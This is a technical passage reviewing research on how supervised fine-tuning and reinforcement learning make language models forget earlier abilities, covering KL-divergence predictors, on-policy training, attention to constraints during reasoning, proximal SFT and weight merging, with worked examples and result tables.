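Huan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models give to the next token, using a measure called KL divergence. For a starting model with probabilities $p_i$ and a trained model with probabilities $q_i$, it is

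$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose a response can begin with only two tokens, "Sure" and "Wait". The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If training changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. If training changes them only to 0.83 and 0.17, the divergence is about 0.02. Identical probabilities give zero. Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the first case gives 0.51, so the order matters.

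On IFEval prompts, the divergence from the base model was 0.283 for SFT without traces and 0.019 for reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, it was 0.372 and 0.084, respectively. SFT substantially changed the model's typical token choices, while reinforcement learning barely changed them outside mathematics.

In another test, Huan and colleagues had each trained model write a response and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. The average rank shifted by 10.6 places for SFT without traces and by 0.98 for reinforcement learning. For the resignation email that the SFT model with traces never finished, they list 158 shifted tokens, many of them "Wait" or "Alternatively", compared with 14 for the reinforcement learning model. But the unfinished response was more than 3,000 tokens long, so the shifted tokens made up only about 5 percent of it.

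These comparisons also inherit a weakness of the training runs, since SFT's much higher learning rate could by itself produce larger shifts.

### A predictor measured on the new task

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. If that holds, a developer could estimate forgetting without testing every old ability.

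The researchers first tested this on a small network that recognised handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Many sets of answers were fully correct, so they could compare solutions close to the starting network with distant ones. KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digits, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Changes in hidden states explained 52 to 55 percent, and changes in the weights 34 to 58 percent, depending on the measure.

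The figure was 71 percent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained separately on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this model's forgetting on six task benchmarks, including IFEval, but none of them tested open-ended chat.

A simple example shows why reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two different right answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Reinforcing right answers moves their probabilities towards 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their original proportions. The divergence of this new distribution from the old one is $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$. If a teacher's examples always contain the less likely right answer, SFT moves the probability of that answer towards 1. The resulting model is also always right, but its divergence from the original is $\ln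 10 \approx 2.3$.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning reaches the fully correct solution closest to the starting model. The proof measures closeness with KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting. On the digits, the direction used in the proof predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93 percent.

If forgetting depends on distance from the starting network, SFT that stays close to that network should also limit forgetting. On the digit task, SFT on the fully correct labels calculated to be closest to the starting network caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

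### Learning from the model's own responses

Huan and colleagues later took the view that on-policy training is the key to transfer. Testing this means separating on-policy data from the other features of reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning protects old abilities because it trains on the model's own responses or because it makes wrong answers less likely. On the science questions, they compared GRPO, which uses the model's own responses and penalises bad ones, with a version that reinforced only the correct responses. They also compared ordinary SFT with SimPO, a preference method that here used other models' right and wrong answers. The version without penalties behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT, so it was the source of the responses that protected old abilities.

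In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion and also measured chat quality. They started with instruction-tuned models and trained each one on precise instructions like those in IFEval, knowledge questions from MMLU, or the arithmetic game Countdown. SFT used correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while GRPO rewarded the model's own correct responses. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates after training.

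| Training task | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 41.6 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Precise instructions | 23.5 | 43.1 | 22.5 | 35.2 |
| MMLU | 11.6 | 41.2 | 19.9 | 36.0 |
| Countdown | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.4 | 34.6 |

GRPO raised Llama's accuracy on the Countdown game by 60 points but left its chat quality measurably unchanged, since its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 0.4 points, well within chance. SFT raised Countdown accuracy by only 25.5 points, and the win rate fell to zero. A slightly worse assistant would still win some comparisons, so the model had probably stopped responding to requests normally.

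Chen and colleagues then removed other features of GRPO one at a time. Without its penalty for drifting from the starting model, GRPO still caused little forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on precise instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare a response with the rest of its group. On MMLU, REINFORCE raised Llama's score by 8.6 points with no average loss on other tasks, while SFT raised it by 11.1 points with an average loss of 38.5 points on other tasks.

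Training on the model's own responses prevents most forgetting only if the responses are recent. When Chen and colleagues collected correct responses from the starting model once and used them for SFT, the models still forgot a lot. Trained this way on Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost an average of 19.5 points on other tasks, compared with 29.5 after SFT on the larger model's responses and 0.9 after GRPO. Collecting new responses at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting on the two tasks where they tried it, following precise instructions and MMLU. They don't report AlpacaEval scores for these variants.

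Training on fixed examples may do harm because they don't cover the contexts that a model's own responses create. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that a student model trained on a teacher's responses learns only in contexts the teacher tends to reach. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, its response drifts steadily further from the contexts it was trained on, especially when the response is long.

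Chen and colleagues suggest another reason, based on a simulation that uses one bell curve for old abilities and another for the new task. SFT amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the target to the model, and reinforcement learning to minimising it in the other direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the first direction uses samples from the target and the second uses samples from the model. When the simulated model also had two curves, reinforcement learning could shift one towards the new task and leave the other in place, while SFT moved probability away from the curve for old abilities. When the model had a single curve, SFT caused slightly less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was very different from anything the model already did.

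The two groups disagree about how closely KL divergence tracks forgetting. Across Chen and colleagues' runs, the correlation between them was only 0.52, and a larger divergence sometimes went with less forgetting. But they pooled tasks on which the divergence ranged from below 1 to above 1,000, so a single straight line could fit the data badly even if divergence tracked forgetting within each task.

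Teacher-written examples don't always do lasting harm to chat quality. Ren and colleagues found that in base models, which have few conversational habits to lose, chat quality dips and then recovers with longer training. Chen and colleagues trained assistants, mostly for two epochs, so some of the loss they measured might also have been temporary. On-policy training doesn't guarantee that chat quality survives either, since DAPO-Qwen-32B's score on IFEval fell. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) proposes mixing in general data during reinforcement learning to keep models that handle both images and text from losing general abilities.

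### Attention to the request

A model with fixed weights can follow instructions less well when it writes a reasoning trace first, and drift between models can't explain that. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They used IFEval and ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions combine several dependent constraints. Reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and all of them on ComplexBench. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2 to 59.0 on IFEval.

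Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained to reason, lost much less, scoring 90.6 on IFEval without its thinking mode and 90.2 with it.

The researchers read more than 1,500 cases. Reasoning helped with formats such as valid JSON and with unusual demands, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but overlooked a simple limit, or added a helpful comment that broke a rule.

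To explain the failures, they measured attention. Before writing each token, a model assigns a weight to every earlier token, which controls how much that token influences the next one. The weights add up to 1. GPT-4o marked the words in each prompt that stated a constraint, and the researchers averaged the attention these words received while the model wrote its answer:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C} a_{j,t},$$

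where $C$ is the set of marked tokens and $a_{j,t}$ is the weight on token $j$ at step $t$, averaged over the model's layers. In most cases the constraints received less attention after a trace. In the detailed results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the drop was larger on prompts where reasoning had made the response worse, mainly in the early and middle layers.

Some of the drop occurs because a trace adds tokens that share the model's attention. If a model spreads its attention evenly over a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 100 tokens, each token gets 0.5 percent. Adding a trace of 300 tokens reduces each share to 0.2 percent, even though attention is still spread evenly. This doesn't explain why the drop was larger in the failures. Li, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a trace's length and how well the model followed instructions, which is evidence against longer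 traces having caused both the larger drop and the failures.

This evidence is correlational, because the researchers never changed the attention weights to see whether the responses improved. A hard prompt might cause both low attention and a broken constraint. Fu and colleagues came closest to an intervention when they repeated the constraint after the trace, and Qwen3-32B obeyed it more often. That fits the attention account, but repeating a constraint could also help for other reasons. Neither study measured whether people liked the responses.

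Li, Yu and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each model to predict when reasoning would help. With this classifier, Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered to 69.7 on IFEval, still below the 75.2 it scored without reasoning.

### Counting what a model loses and gains

A benchmark average can stay the same while a model changes a great deal. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If, after training, it fails 15 questions, or a quarter of the questions it used to get right, and solves 15 that it used to get wrong, its score is still 60.

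*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models question by question. If $F$ is the share of questions that went from right to wrong and $B$ the share that went from wrong to right, the average score changes by $B - F$, and that difference alone doesn't reveal either share.

Lucky guesses complicate the count on multiple-choice tests. With $k$ options and scores $a$ before and $b$ after, Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting due to luck as

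$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b)$$

and subtract it from $F$. In the example, with four options, this is $0.4/3 \times 0.4$, or about 5 percent, so forgetting falls from 15 to about 10 percent.

The correction for guessing may be too small. If an unchanged model guessed again on every question it didn't know, it would miss three in four of the questions it had first guessed correctly. With 13 lucky answers per 100 questions, that is about 10 percent of the test. Some of the low forgetting in the study could therefore be noise.

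When developers trained base models to reason, the models usually forgot less than 10 percent. They lost more on questions about culture and general knowledge, and improved greatly in mathematics and logic. Assistants trained on small sets of reasoning examples, such as s1.1, also forgot little, but Zhao and colleagues found that s1.1-32B lost 40 points on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions. The model seems to have kept its knowledge but become worse at following instructions, which matters more in conversation.

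Harmon and colleagues saw the same thing when they inspected responses by hand. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put the answer inside a program or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. An apparent loss of knowledge can therefore be a failure to give the answer in the right format.

Unlike Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues, they also report that SFT and reinforcement learning produced similar patterns. Their evidence for this is weaker because they compared released models that differed in data and starting points.

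### Limiting each update

If large, sudden changes cause the damage, limiting them should prevent it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrowed such a limit from PPO. For each token of an example, they compare its probability under the current model with its probability under a recent copy, and maximise

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}},\; 1+\epsilon\right).$$

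With $\epsilon = 0.28$, a token that starts at probability 0.10 stops producing a gradient once its probability passes 0.128. The probability can rise further only after the copy is refreshed, so reaching 0.9 takes about nine refreshes. The tokens that hit the limit were mostly words like "wait" and "alternatively", which are typical of long traces.

The researchers trained two assistants on mathematics with long traces. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks.

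| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 73.9 | 20.1 | 78.1 |
| Standard SFT | 48.0 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 33.5 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 47.1 | 55.4 | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 69.8 |
| Standard SFT first, then proximal | 48.2 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 33.1 |

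Proximal SFT gave up about one point in mathematics but prevented most of the loss on IFEval. This is good evidence that training on fixed examples need not badly damage an assistant, so on-policy data can't be the only protection. A short warm-up with standard SFT was enough to cause the full loss, and proximal training afterwards didn't repair it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics didn't repair it either. Qwen scored 53.9 on IFEval when reinforcement learning followed standard SFT, and 73.7 when it followed proximal SFT. On-policy training seems to preserve both the good and bad behavior a model starts with.

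The failure of the KL penalty is some evidence against the view that total drift is what matters, though Zhu and colleagues tried only one penalty strength. When they never refreshed the copy, which keeps the model near its starting point throughout, Qwen's IFEval score rose to 76.5, but the model learned little mathematics. Gradual change seems to have worked better than a penalty or a fixed boundary.

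Zhu and colleagues measured chat quality only in a separate experiment without mathematics training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, then applied DPO.

| First stage | AlpacaEval 2, before and after DPO | Arena-Hard, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 12.2 → 17.0 | 17.9 → 26.5 |
| Proximal SFT | 11.8 → 23.3 | 11.4 → 36.4 |
| Proximal SFT, twice as many steps | 12.0 → 19.3 | 17.4 → 30.2 |

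Proximal SFT showed an advantage in chat only after DPO. Before that, it was well behind standard SFT on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Standard SFT concentrated probability on particular responses, which left preference training less room to change them. A chat score measured right after SFT can therefore be a poor guide to the finished assistant. The experiment doesn't show whether proximal SFT on mathematics would preserve open-ended chat as well as it preserved IFEval scores.

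### Merging with the original

A developer can also try to undo some of the drift after training by averaging the weights of the two models:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{before}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 moves back to 0.5. If the harm and the new skill both grew smoothly with distance, some intermediate $\alpha$ might keep most of the skill and remove much of the harm.

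Harmon and colleagues tried mixing each of three 7-billion-parameter models with its starting model. Adding even a little of the starting model hurt Qwen2.5-Coder's performance and severely hurt OpenThinker3's. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still lost some of its earlier knowledge.

Harmon and colleagues suspect that their checkpoints were too far apart for averaging to work. Huan and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this: OpenThinker3-7B had one of the largest shifts in hidden states in their audit, at 5,228 on non-reasoning prompts. Harmon and colleagues also merged only two checkpoints at a time, while earlier work often combined eight or more. They did not score the merged models on chat.
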